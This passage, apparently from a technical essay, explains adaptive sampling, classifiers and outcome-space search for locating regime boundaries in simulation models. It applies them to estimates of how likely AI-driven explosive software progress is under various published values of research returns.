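Lamperti and colleagues trained one surrogate on labels and another on a numerical output. With 2,500 runs, the first found about 80 per cent of the positive settings and the second about 90 per cent. The comparison is loose because a positive label required both average growth above 2 per cent a period and frequent extreme fluctuations, while the numerical output measured only the fluctuations.

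The other example, a model of traders in a stock market, allows a fairer test. The number is a p-value for how well the simulated returns match real ones, and the label records whether it exceeds 5 per cent. The number version found almost 95 per cent of the positive settings, and the label version found about 75 per cent. Learning only the label discards any useful information in the number behind it.

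A final test on the Island model used 500 labelled settings. A setting counted as growing if its average growth over 100 random runs was above 0.5 per cent. About 94 to 95 per cent of the settings that the surrogate predicted would grow did so, rising to 99 per cent after an adjustment to the predicted probabilities. But these figures don't measure how well the surrogate places the boundary, because positive predictions are easy to get right deep inside the growing region.

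### Choosing between regression and labels

To choose between regression and labels, the modeller takes two runs with different labels, bisects between them a few times, and compares the outputs at each stage. If the gap shrinks toward zero, the output is continuous and regression is the better choice. If the gap stays about the same size, as it does for the ball that stops at 1 metre or 2 metres, the output jumps and the modeller should use labels.

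It helps to look first for a transformation that removes the jump. For dA/dt = A²(b − t), the final value of A jumps at the boundary, but v = 1/A starts at 1 and follows dv/dt = t − b, which passes smoothly through zero. The lowest value of v is 1 − b²/2, which is positive if A stays finite and negative if A blows up. Runs at b = 1.38 and b = 1.42 give 0.0478 and −0.0082, and a straight line between them crosses zero at 1.4141, close to the true boundary of 1.4142. A classifier with the same two runs would put the boundary at their midpoint, 1.40.

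A useful transformed output has to be finite on both sides and has to cross the threshold, not merely touch it.

| Output | At the boundary | What to use |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of 1/g over the first doublings | Crosses zero smoothly | Regression |
| Log of the time for 24 doublings | Crosses the threshold smoothly | Regression |
| Blow-up date | Infinite on one side | Slope of 1/g if the power law holds, otherwise labels |
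| 1/T* | Zero on the whole fading side | Slope of 1/g if the power law holds, otherwise labels |
| Final state that switches between two levels | Jumps | Labels |
| No value returned | Missing on one side | Finer time steps first, then labels |

A regression surrogate can also be reused for many thresholds, while a classifier needs new labels, and usually new runs, for each. Betti and colleagues point out that if the thresholds are close together, the boundary for one is a good starting point for finding the next.

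A modeller who can't tell which case applies can start with regression, which did well on the rolling ball when there were few runs. If the F1 score on a separate set of test runs stops improving, the modeller can switch to a classifier and train it on the labels from all the earlier runs.

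## How are regimes found that nobody named in advance?

A classifier trained only on the labels "explosive" and "fading" gives one of them to every run, including a run in which growth stalls and restarts. A modeller has to notice such a run before any program can label it, and is less likely to notice it when the search concentrates runs near a known boundary. Some researchers therefore search for new kinds of behaviour. They place each run where the output may be unlike any seen so far, and group the runs afterwards.

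### Sampling by outcome

Pruyt and Islam's *On generating and exploring the behavior space of complex models* (2015) describes a method for finding regimes that nobody named in advance in system dynamics models, which represent a system as stocks, flows and feedback loops. The first phase samples and simulates repeatedly, using the behaviour of earlier runs to choose new settings. The second phase groups the runs by type of behaviour, traces each group back to the settings that produced it, and picks a few representative runs. On two well-known models, the method generated a wide range of behaviours and linked them to distinct areas of parameter space.

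*Scenario generation using adaptive sampling* (Islam and Pruyt, 2016) applies the same idea to a model of resource scarcity. It characterises each time path by its roughness, which separates paths that swing up and down from smooth ones. Sampling designs fixed in advance can't guarantee to reveal every behaviour such a model can produce, and the adaptive search was useful for finding scenarios nobody had considered. An earlier conference paper on mineral and metal scarcity, *Adaptive sampling to explore the behavioral spectrum of system dynamics models*, also found behaviours that random sampling missed.

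Chérel, Cottineau and Reuillon (2015), in *Beyond Corroboration*, use a grid of outcomes. The modeller chooses two or three measurements of a finished run and divides the range of each into steps, so that every run falls into one cell. The search then goes as follows:

1. Run the model at random settings and count the runs in each cell.
2. Draw two past runs at random and keep the one from the emptier cell. Do this again to get a second "parent".
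3. Mix the parameter values of the two parents and change the result slightly at random.
4. Run the model at the new setting, add 1 to the count of its cell, and return to step 2.

Only one run per cell stays in the pool of possible parents, so a common behaviour can't crowd out a rare one. The grid also removes the need to define a distance between runs, which is awkward to do when the measurements are unrelated.

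Chérel and colleagues tested the search on a flocking model with five free parameters, for which physicists had already described five kinds of collective motion. The search found all five. It also found many patterns that a regular grid and two other space-filling designs missed, and it missed only a few that those designs found.

Chérel and colleagues mainly apply their method to an eight-parameter model of 1,145 Soviet cities. They measured the inequality between city sizes, the change in total population, and the number of times that growth changed direction. The search found 4,555 distinct outcomes. In some of them the cities lose half their people within 30 years, which the researchers treat as evidence against the model's assumptions.

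New outcomes stopped appearing after about 13.5 million runs, though the search continued to 36 million. Chérel and colleagues warn that a slowdown doesn't prove the list is complete, because the remaining outcomes may come from settings that are very hard to reach. Each run took about 40 seconds, and 5,000 computing units finished the whole search in about a week. If each run took an hour, the first 13.5 million alone would take the same 5,000 units nearly four months. EMA Workbench, an exploratory-modelling package, includes a similar search called *outputspace exploration*.

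### Letting a program choose the measurements

A grid of outcomes works only if the modeller knows what to measure. Falk, Roach and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-driven search for novel non-equilibrium behaviors*, let a program learn that from the runs. They studied the Kuramoto model, in which many oscillators, each with its own natural pace, pull one another into step. Their search has five steps:

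1. Run the model at random settings and save the time paths.
2. Train a neural network to compress each path into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the path. Each run becomes a point in a small "behaviour space".
3. Pick a random target in the box that encloses all the points so far.
4. Find the past run closest to the target, change its parameters by a small random step, and run the model there.
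5. Repeat from step 3, retraining the network at regular intervals.

In the simplest version, the only parameter is K, the strength of the pull between the oscillators. When there are very many oscillators, they fall into step if K is above about 0.16 and drift independently if it is below. If K ranges from 0 to 1, only about 16 per cent of evenly spread runs would show the drifting state. The search was not given this threshold, but it shifted its runs toward small K as it went on. A fixed random projection, which needs no training, did better than the neural network here because the raw paths already differed so much.

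The search was more useful in a version with three populations of oscillators and ten parameters, where a grid with only three levels per parameter needs 59,049 runs. After 800 random runs, it began to cover a wider range of behaviour than random sampling did. It also found a state that Falk and colleagues did not recognise, in which the oscillators within each population were in step and two populations moved together, but the third ran at a different pace.

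They then looked for the same state in a model with two populations, where algebra gives the boundary. Let ψ be the phase gap between the populations, Δ the difference between their internal pulls, K the pull between them, and β a fixed offset. Then

dψ/dt = −(Δ cos β + 2K sin β sin ψ)

The gap can settle only if the second term can cancel the first, which requires |Δ| ≤ 2K tan β. Otherwise the gap never stops changing. Simulations with 32 oscillators showed the predicted transition.

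Step 4 is the weak point of the method. Where a whole region of parameter space gives the same behaviour, small random steps drift without direction. The result then depends heavily on the first random runs, and the problem gets worse as parameters are added. In a version with 100 parameters, many of the interesting behaviours involved only one population, and the researchers had seen such behaviours before. They rated each group of runs for interest and started a second search that mostly rejected runs resembling the dull groups. The second search found many new patterns involving several populations at once, but it relied on the researchers' judgement of what counted as new.

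### Sorting the outputs first

Agent-based models simulate many individuals and their interactions, and can shift suddenly from one collective outcome to another. In *Exploring the behavior space of agent-based simulation models using random forest metamodels*, Edali and Yücel (2019) first examine a sample of outputs to decide whether to keep them as numbers or sort them into categories. They then fit a random forest, which approximates the simulation using many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data, and run more simulations where the forest's predictions are least certain.

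On two well-known agent-based models, forests trained on adaptively chosen runs were more accurate than forests trained on random runs. The added runs also fell along the edges of tipping points and at settings with counter-intuitive results, so a modeller can learn about the model from where the search goes. A related thesis, *Analysis of agent-based simulation models through metamodeling* (2019), covers models of neighbourhood segregation and road traffic, and applies the approach to measures against influenza.

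Yurdadön (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling with Feature Elimination for Agent-Based Models*, measures uncertainty by how much the trees' predictions differ. Suppose five trees predict that 70, 71, 70, 72 and 71 per cent of a household's neighbours will be its own kind at one setting, and 52, 98, 55, 97 and 54 per cent at another. Both sets average about 71, but their standard deviations are 0.7 and 21, so the next run uses the second setting, which probably lies near a tipping point.

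This method beat both random sampling and a fixed design on the segregation model. Adding dummy parameters that don't affect the output made the forest less accurate, but Yurdadön recovered much of the lost accuracy by dropping unimportant parameters during the search.

### What counts as a different kind of growth?

A search of this sort on a growth model should be able to return at least five kinds of path.

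| Behaviour | Growth rate | Lengths of successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | Keeps falling | Keep getting longer |
| Steady | Settles at a constant | Become equal |
| Accelerating, then capped | Rises, then falls to zero | Shrink, then lengthen |
| Singular | Infinite at a finite date | Shrink fast enough to have a finite sum |
| Stop-and-start | Rises and falls repeatedly | Shrink and lengthen by turns |

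This list omits the double-exponential growth that Li and colleagues found in their delayed model. Its doubling times eventually shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These add up to infinity, so the growth never becomes singular, but a labelling program written from the table would probably classify it as "singular".

Growth could stop and start if, for example, new chips arrived in large batches. Pruyt (2015), in *From Modelling Uncertain Surprises to Simulating Black Swans*, adds discrete surprises to models of the Ebola epidemic and of vaccine development, and warns that adding many of them can make the space of settings grow very quickly. To detect stop-and-start growth, a modeller can count how often the growth rate switches between rising and falling, much as Chérel and colleagues counted reversals in city growth. If progress arrives at random moments, almost every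 run has such switches, so the count should use doubling times averaged over repeated runs.

### How the distance decides the groups

Grouping runs by the shape of their time paths requires a distance between paths. The four finite runs in the opening table, for example, start at A = 1 with a growth rate of 0.69 a year.

| ε | A after 10 years | log₁₀ A | Share of the growth in log A that came in the first 5 years |
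|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 20 | 1.3 | 67% |
| −0.05 | 380 | 2.6 | 54% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 5,000 | 3.7 | 45% |

If a program splits the runs into two groups at the widest gap, the groups depend on the measure used. With A, the widest gap is between 1,000 and 5,000, so the explosive run stands alone. With log A or the share in the last column, the strongly fading run stands alone. The cut based on A matches the regime boundary, but only because of which runs are in the table, since the paths change smoothly across ε = 0 and any gap there comes from the choice of runs.

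The last column does contain the information, since 50 per cent marks steady growth, but a modeller has to name that threshold in advance to use it. The column would also show 100 per cent for a run that accelerates and hits its ceiling within five years, grouping it with the fading runs.

The choice of distance matters more when paths diverge. Two more runs, with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.14, blow up after 14.4 and 10.3 years. At ten years, A is about 135,000 in the first and 80 billion in the second. Clustering the six runs by A into two groups isolates the run at 80 billion. Clustering them into three also isolates the run at 135,000, but leaves the four original runs together, although some fade and others explode. A run that blows up within the ten years is infinitely far from every other run.

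Logarithms narrow these gaps but leave the infinity in place, while bounded transforms remove it but lose detail among the fastest runs. Another option is to compare runs by the logarithm of how long each successive doubling takes. Every run of the power-law model then becomes a straight line with slope −ε, capped growth becomes a valley, and double-exponential growth becomes a falling curve that flattens out. However, fading runs may take a very long time to complete as many doublings as the others.

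A grid of outcomes has the same weakness. If each cell covers one order of magnitude of A after ten years, ordinary computer arithmetic allows 308 cells above A = 1, and 296 of them can be reached only with ε between about 0.141 and 0.144. That strip lies just below the value at which A blows up at exactly ten years, so the search would use most of its runs on an artefact of the end date. Chérel and colleagues avoided this in the city model by recording any population increase above 500 million as exactly 500 million.

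### Breadth against precision

These searches cover more kinds of outcome than a boundary search, but they locate each boundary less precisely, partly because their runs may not fall near one. In *Detecting qualitatively different behaviours in complex models*, Boschetti started from 20 random settings of a two-parameter population model and searched for unusual paths. The final runs clustered at extreme parameter values, where behaviour may be most unusual but there need not be a boundary.

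In *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024) group runs of a protest movement model by the paths of several outputs at once, then trace each group back to a region of parameter space. A common tool for the last step starts with a box around all the parameter settings and shrinks it one parameter at a time. The box only approximates the region, so modellers judge it by its coverage (the share of the group's runs that fall inside it) and its density (the share of runs inside it that belong to the group).

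A box fits a slanted boundary badly. In the one-equation model, growth explodes when λ is above β. If both range evenly from 0 to 1, the largest box that contains only explosive settings covers half of them. Widening it to λ above 0.25 and β below 0.75 raises the coverage to 88 per cent, but growth then fades in 22 per cent of the settings inside. Steinmann and colleagues add that modellers should check whether the groups differ in ways that people would recognise, rather than assume they do.

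Concentrating runs where the output changes fastest can leave much of the parameter space unexplored. In *Mapping Complex Agent-Based Model Parameter Spaces Using Metamodels and Mixed Adaptive Sampling*, Kulkarni, Krejci and Chen (2026) compared two ways of choosing runs to train a random forest on a segregation model and on a larger model of a crowd-delivery platform. Purely sequential sampling could bunch runs in the most nonlinear regions, while a mixed design covered more of the space and still refined the complex regions.

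A modeller can also search for new regimes first and then locate their boundaries, as Falk and colleagues did when they found an unfamiliar state by search and its boundary by algebra. Where algebra fails, the search still supplies the starting runs that bisection and the classifiers of the last section need, at least one on each side of the boundary. It may also reach a small, separate explosive region that a few dozen random starting runs would miss. The modeller then labels each new behaviour and uses the rest of the budget to refine one boundary at a time.

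## What probability statements does a located boundary support?

The runs of an adaptive search don't show how likely an explosion is, because the search picks settings for their closeness to the boundary, not their plausibility. In the worked example, four bisections at initial speed-ups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 took 24 runs, of which 15 (63 per cent) were fast. If a modeller believes that the speed-up is log-uniform between 2 and 32, and that r follows the log-normal prior of Li and colleagues, which has a median of 1.23, the probability of a fast run is about 70 per cent. A second modeller, who puts the median of r at 0.8 with the same spread, gets about 36 per cent. The search would give both modellers the same 15 fast runs out of 24.

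The share of explosive runs also depends on the starting interval. Six bisection steps toward r = 1 give three explosive runs if the search starts with the interval from 0.5 to 2, and four if it starts with 0.5 to 3.

Statisticians can sometimes correct a lopsided sample by weighting. In importance sampling, a program draws settings from a distribution q that favours the region of interest, then multiplies each result by p/q, where p is the density the modeller believes. An adaptive search has no fixed q, since each run depends on the ones before. A modeller could fit a q to the explosive region afterwards and draw fresh runs from it, but Booth and Renganathan (2024), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, object that the answer then depends on an arbitrary choice of q. Two different choices could produce the same runs and outputs, and the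 weights would still give different probabilities.

### Fit, draw and count

The usual procedure in reliability engineering keeps the search and the probabilities apart:

1. Write down a probability distribution for the uncertain parameters.
2. Locate the boundary with adaptive runs, and fit a surrogate or classifier that can label any setting.
3. Draw a large number of settings from the distribution and label each one with the surrogate, which costs almost nothing.
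4. Report the share of draws with the label "explosive", together with the distribution.

The earlier figure of 70 per cent came from this procedure, with the boundary drawn as a curve of r against the speed-up. For the one-equation model the boundary is r = 1, and 74 per cent of the prior probability lies above it.

With M draws, the standard error of a share P is √(P(1 − P)/M). When P is 74 per cent, 1,900 draws reduce the standard error to one percentage point. Engineers need far more draws because they study rare failures. Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that probability takes about a million draws.

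An error in the boundary's location shifts the probability in proportion to the prior's density there. Near r = 1 this prior has a density of almost exactly 1 per unit of r, so moving the boundary by 0.01 moves the probability by one percentage point. If the search has shown only that the boundary lies between 0.975 and 1.025, 72 per cent of draws are explosive, 23 per cent are not, and 5 per cent are undecided, so the probability of explosive growth is between 72 and 77 per cent. Bisection from 0.4 and 3.6 reaches an interval this narrow in six runs, and three more runs reduce the undecided share to 0.6 per cent.

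A poor labelling rule causes a larger error. Using a five-year horizon lowers the estimated probability to 63 per cent, and using a ten-year horizon lowers it to 69 per cent. These are correct probabilities of a blow-up by the horizon, but not of explosive growth.

### Checking the boundary before counting

Held-out runs are runs of the real model that the modeller keeps back from fitting. They should come from the prior, because the search's own runs cluster around the parts of the boundary already found. Suppose the surrogate labels 74 per cent of a large sample explosive, and the modeller then runs the model at 200 fresh draws. The surrogate gets four wrong, calling three explosive runs fading and one fading run explosive. It therefore undercounts explosive runs by two in 200, or one percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 75 per cent, with a standard error of about one point. An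 estimate from the 200 runs alone, without the surrogate, would have a standard error of about three points.

Held-out runs also help find missed pieces of the explosive region. If a separate piece holds 5 per cent of the prior's probability, 59 random draws have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. The draws may miss a piece with much less probability. Such a piece can't change the count by much, but it would still matter to someone who wanted a complete map.

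Held-out runs can't reveal a bad labelling rule, because the same rule labels them. A modeller can test the rule on a model with a known answer. For the one-equation model, the whole program, from solver to final count, should return 74 per cent. A program with a hidden five-year horizon would return 63 per cent. An equation such as dA/dt = A log A tests for the opposite mistake, labelling finite growth as a blow-up, since every run should come out finite.

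Booth and Renganathan follow the same principle with four test functions of two to six parameters. They evaluated each function ten billion times to compute its true failure probability, and these probabilities range from about 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 10,000. One function has four separate failure regions. After 50 runs, a surrogate for it followed the surface fairly closely but mislabeled settings near the boundary.

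### When to stop searching

On that function, the estimated probability changed a lot at first and then levelled off. After 100 runs, the search had found about as much as it would after 150. Booth and Renganathan therefore update the estimate after every tenth run and stop the search when two changes in a row are smaller than the standard error of the count. With a probability of 74 per cent and 10,000 draws, that standard error is 0.44 percentage points. Each update must use the same draws, because new draws would change the estimate even if the boundary stayed the same. They also require at least ten observed failures, because a search that has found none keeps giving an estimate of zero, which would meet the stopping rule.

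Other stopping rules require more judgement from the modeller. *Accelerated Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design via Conditional Density Estimation and Informative Data* (2025) stops when the relative change in the estimate falls below a chosen tolerance. Booth and Renganathan criticise a similar rule from earlier work, because a loose tolerance ends the search too soon, a tight one wastes runs, and modellers have little guidance on choosing the tolerance. *Surrogate modeling for probability distribution estimation* (2024) compares two rules and finds that the one based on variance gives more accurate estimates but needs more runs. It also ends the search only after the rule has held several times in a row.

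No rule of this kind can detect a region that the search has missed. The estimate stabilizes just as well when the search has thoroughly refined only three of the boundary's four pieces, so the held-out draws are still necessary after the rule is satisfied.

Booth and Renganathan use the runs left over from the search on the draws whose labels are most doubtful, and replace the surrogate's label with the real one. In their tests, this did better than importance sampling or using every run for the search. Choosing every run from the prior's draws worked poorly because failures were so rare that the first surrogate had almost none to learn from. A takeoff model with this prior wouldn't have that problem, since three draws in four are explosive.

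### How strong is the evidence on r?

A well-checked boundary contributes an error of a point or two. The prior contributes much more, and it comes from a handful of estimates.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Probability that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chess engine | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 13% |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 74% |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 97% |
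| Forethought, AI software | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 58% |
| Tadepalli, efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |

The last column is calculated using a normal distribution for the chess estimate, log-normal distributions for the two from Ho and Whitfill, and a log-uniform distribution for Forethought's. Tadepalli's figure comes from his own simulation. The prior used so far matches the computer-vision row. With the language-model row, the same boundary at r = 1 would give a probability of 97 per cent, and with the chess row, 13 per cent.

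Epoch AI puts the most weight on chess, which has the best records, but chess programming is less like AI research than computer vision is. The computer-vision estimate, however, measures how much compute it takes to train a system, while the feedback loop needs software that takes less compute to run. For comparison, estimates for the whole American economy are only 0.25 to 0.32.

Ho and Whitfill point out faults in their own input measures. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which owe much to computer vision. Their second method uses only an AI company's staff and chips, so it leaves out academic research. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would probably raise r. For output, they have only an average rate of software progress and must assume that the rate was constant.

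Forethought starts from an earlier computer-vision estimate and adjusts it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency doubles 1.4 times per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
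| Researchers no longer get ever-larger machines to find new ideas on | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Forethought doubles r to adjust for capability. Its evidence is small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Those factors would give a final r of about 1.0 and 1.5, respectively. Forethought also estimates r at 1 to 2 by counting only lower running costs, not capability, but that estimate skips the three downward adjustments at the bottom of the table. Applying them in the same proportions would give 0.3 to 0.6, so the case for r above 1 depends heavily on how much extra capability is worth.

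The newest estimate, from Tadepalli in October 2026, pools four measures of how fast AI gets more efficient. Dividing each by the growth in research staff gives returns of 1.36 from the prices of running models, 1.15 from the cost of training language models, 1.07 from computer vision, and 0.10 from a study that counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. This disagreement is the main source of uncertainty in his result. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the variance in whether a draw explodes, compared with 24 per cent for learning all five other inputs together. The share of draws that explode rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

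Tadepalli's overall figure of 49 per cent is the share of draws from distributions that he chose to span the published evidence. He warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion, and he doesn't think the noisy data from past AI development can support a precise probability. The same caution applies to the 74 per cent.

### What drives Forethought's 60 and 20 per cent

Forethought's full Monte Carlo over its four inputs gives, after rounding, a 60 per cent chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year and a 20 per cent chance of at least ten. The initial speed-up alone can help explain the first figure. If software kept doubling at the same pace after the speed-up, three years of progress would fit into one year if the speed-up was at least 6. A log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32 puts 60 per cent of its probability at or above 6.

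| Progress | Forethought's simulation | Speed-up alone, at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years' worth in a year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years' worth in a year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years' worth in four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years' worth in four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a year, the runs that accelerate roughly cancel out the runs that slow down or hit the ceiling, so the headline figures are about what the guess at the initial speed-up alone would imply. The effect of the feedback loop is visible in the four-month figures, which require a pace that few or no runs have on the first day.

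Within that total, the probability still depends heavily on r. At r = 0.8 the critical speed-up is about 18, which implies a 21 per cent chance of three years' progress in one year. At r = 1.2 it is 4.8, which implies a 68 per cent chance. At r = 2.4, every speed-up in the range is enough.

Forethought's variants give some idea of how robust the figures are. Making developers shorten their training runs as progress accelerates changes the one-year results by no more than two points. The gradual-boost variant starts with today's AI, when the ceiling is further away and returns have not yet worsened, so Forethought raises the median r to 1.7 and the median distance to the ceiling from 11 to 14 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years' progress rises only from 56 to 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years' progress rises from 17 to 32 per cent. Forethought thinks the higher inputs probably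 explain the increases. It considers the distance to the ceiling especially uncertain, and advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

### The form of the model matters more than the search

People who expect acceleration and people who expect bottlenecks can agree on an estimate of r and still disagree about what it implies. GovAI reasons that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Forethought expects the software loop to last for at least several orders of magnitude of algorithmic improvement, and notes that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt it would last for more than one.

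Much of the dispute is about whether experiments need more computing power as the largest models grow. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ depended on the answer, which GovAI considers open. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve the extrapolation.

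Whether training time and data will limit progress is also in dispute. Training runs can take three months or more, but developers can also improve a model repeatedly after training. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain the current pace past 2028, but models already learn mathematics and coding from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. GovAI doubts that this works as well in fields such as biology, where feedback is slower and noisier.

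Each of these objections adds something to the growth equation, which can move or remove the boundary. The table uses the same log-normal prior on r throughout.

| Change | Boundary | Share of the prior that explodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | r = 1 | 74% |
| Search error of 0.025 either way | r = 0.975 to 1.025 | 72% to 77% |
| Five-year horizon | r = 1.11 | 63% |
| Growing diversion of AI labour, with γ = 0.2 | r = 1.25 | 48% |
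| Experiments need computing power that stays fixed | r = 3 | 0.3% |
| Fixed deployment delay | none | 0% |

The diversion row uses the rule from Li and colleagues, under which 37 per cent of AI labour goes to other work once software is ten times better and 75 per cent once it is a thousand times better. In the last row, zero means that no run reaches infinity, though runs with r above 1 still grow double-exponentially.

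The row for experiments uses Ho and Whitfill's correction, which divides r by three because computing power makes up about two thirds of research spending. The correction assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1; at any lower elasticity, no r is high enough for an explosion. Applying it to Forethought's 1.2 would be partly double counting, because that figure already includes a milder allowance for scarce computing power. The correction moves the boundary from 1 to 3, a shift 80 times the search error in the second row. With the language-model estimate of r, it lowers the probability from 97 per cent to 7.

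A modeller who isn't sure which form is right can average over them. If the only doubt is whether experiments hold progress back as in that correction, the overall probability of explosion is about 74 per cent multiplied by the chance that there is no bottleneck. That gives about 60 per cent if the chance of a bottleneck is 20 per cent, 37 per cent at even odds, and 15 per cent if it is 80 per cent. Locating either boundary more exactly would hardly change these figures. Evidence on the bottleneck would have to come from outside the simulation. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each improves the software. GovAI wants companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and the running of AI researchers.
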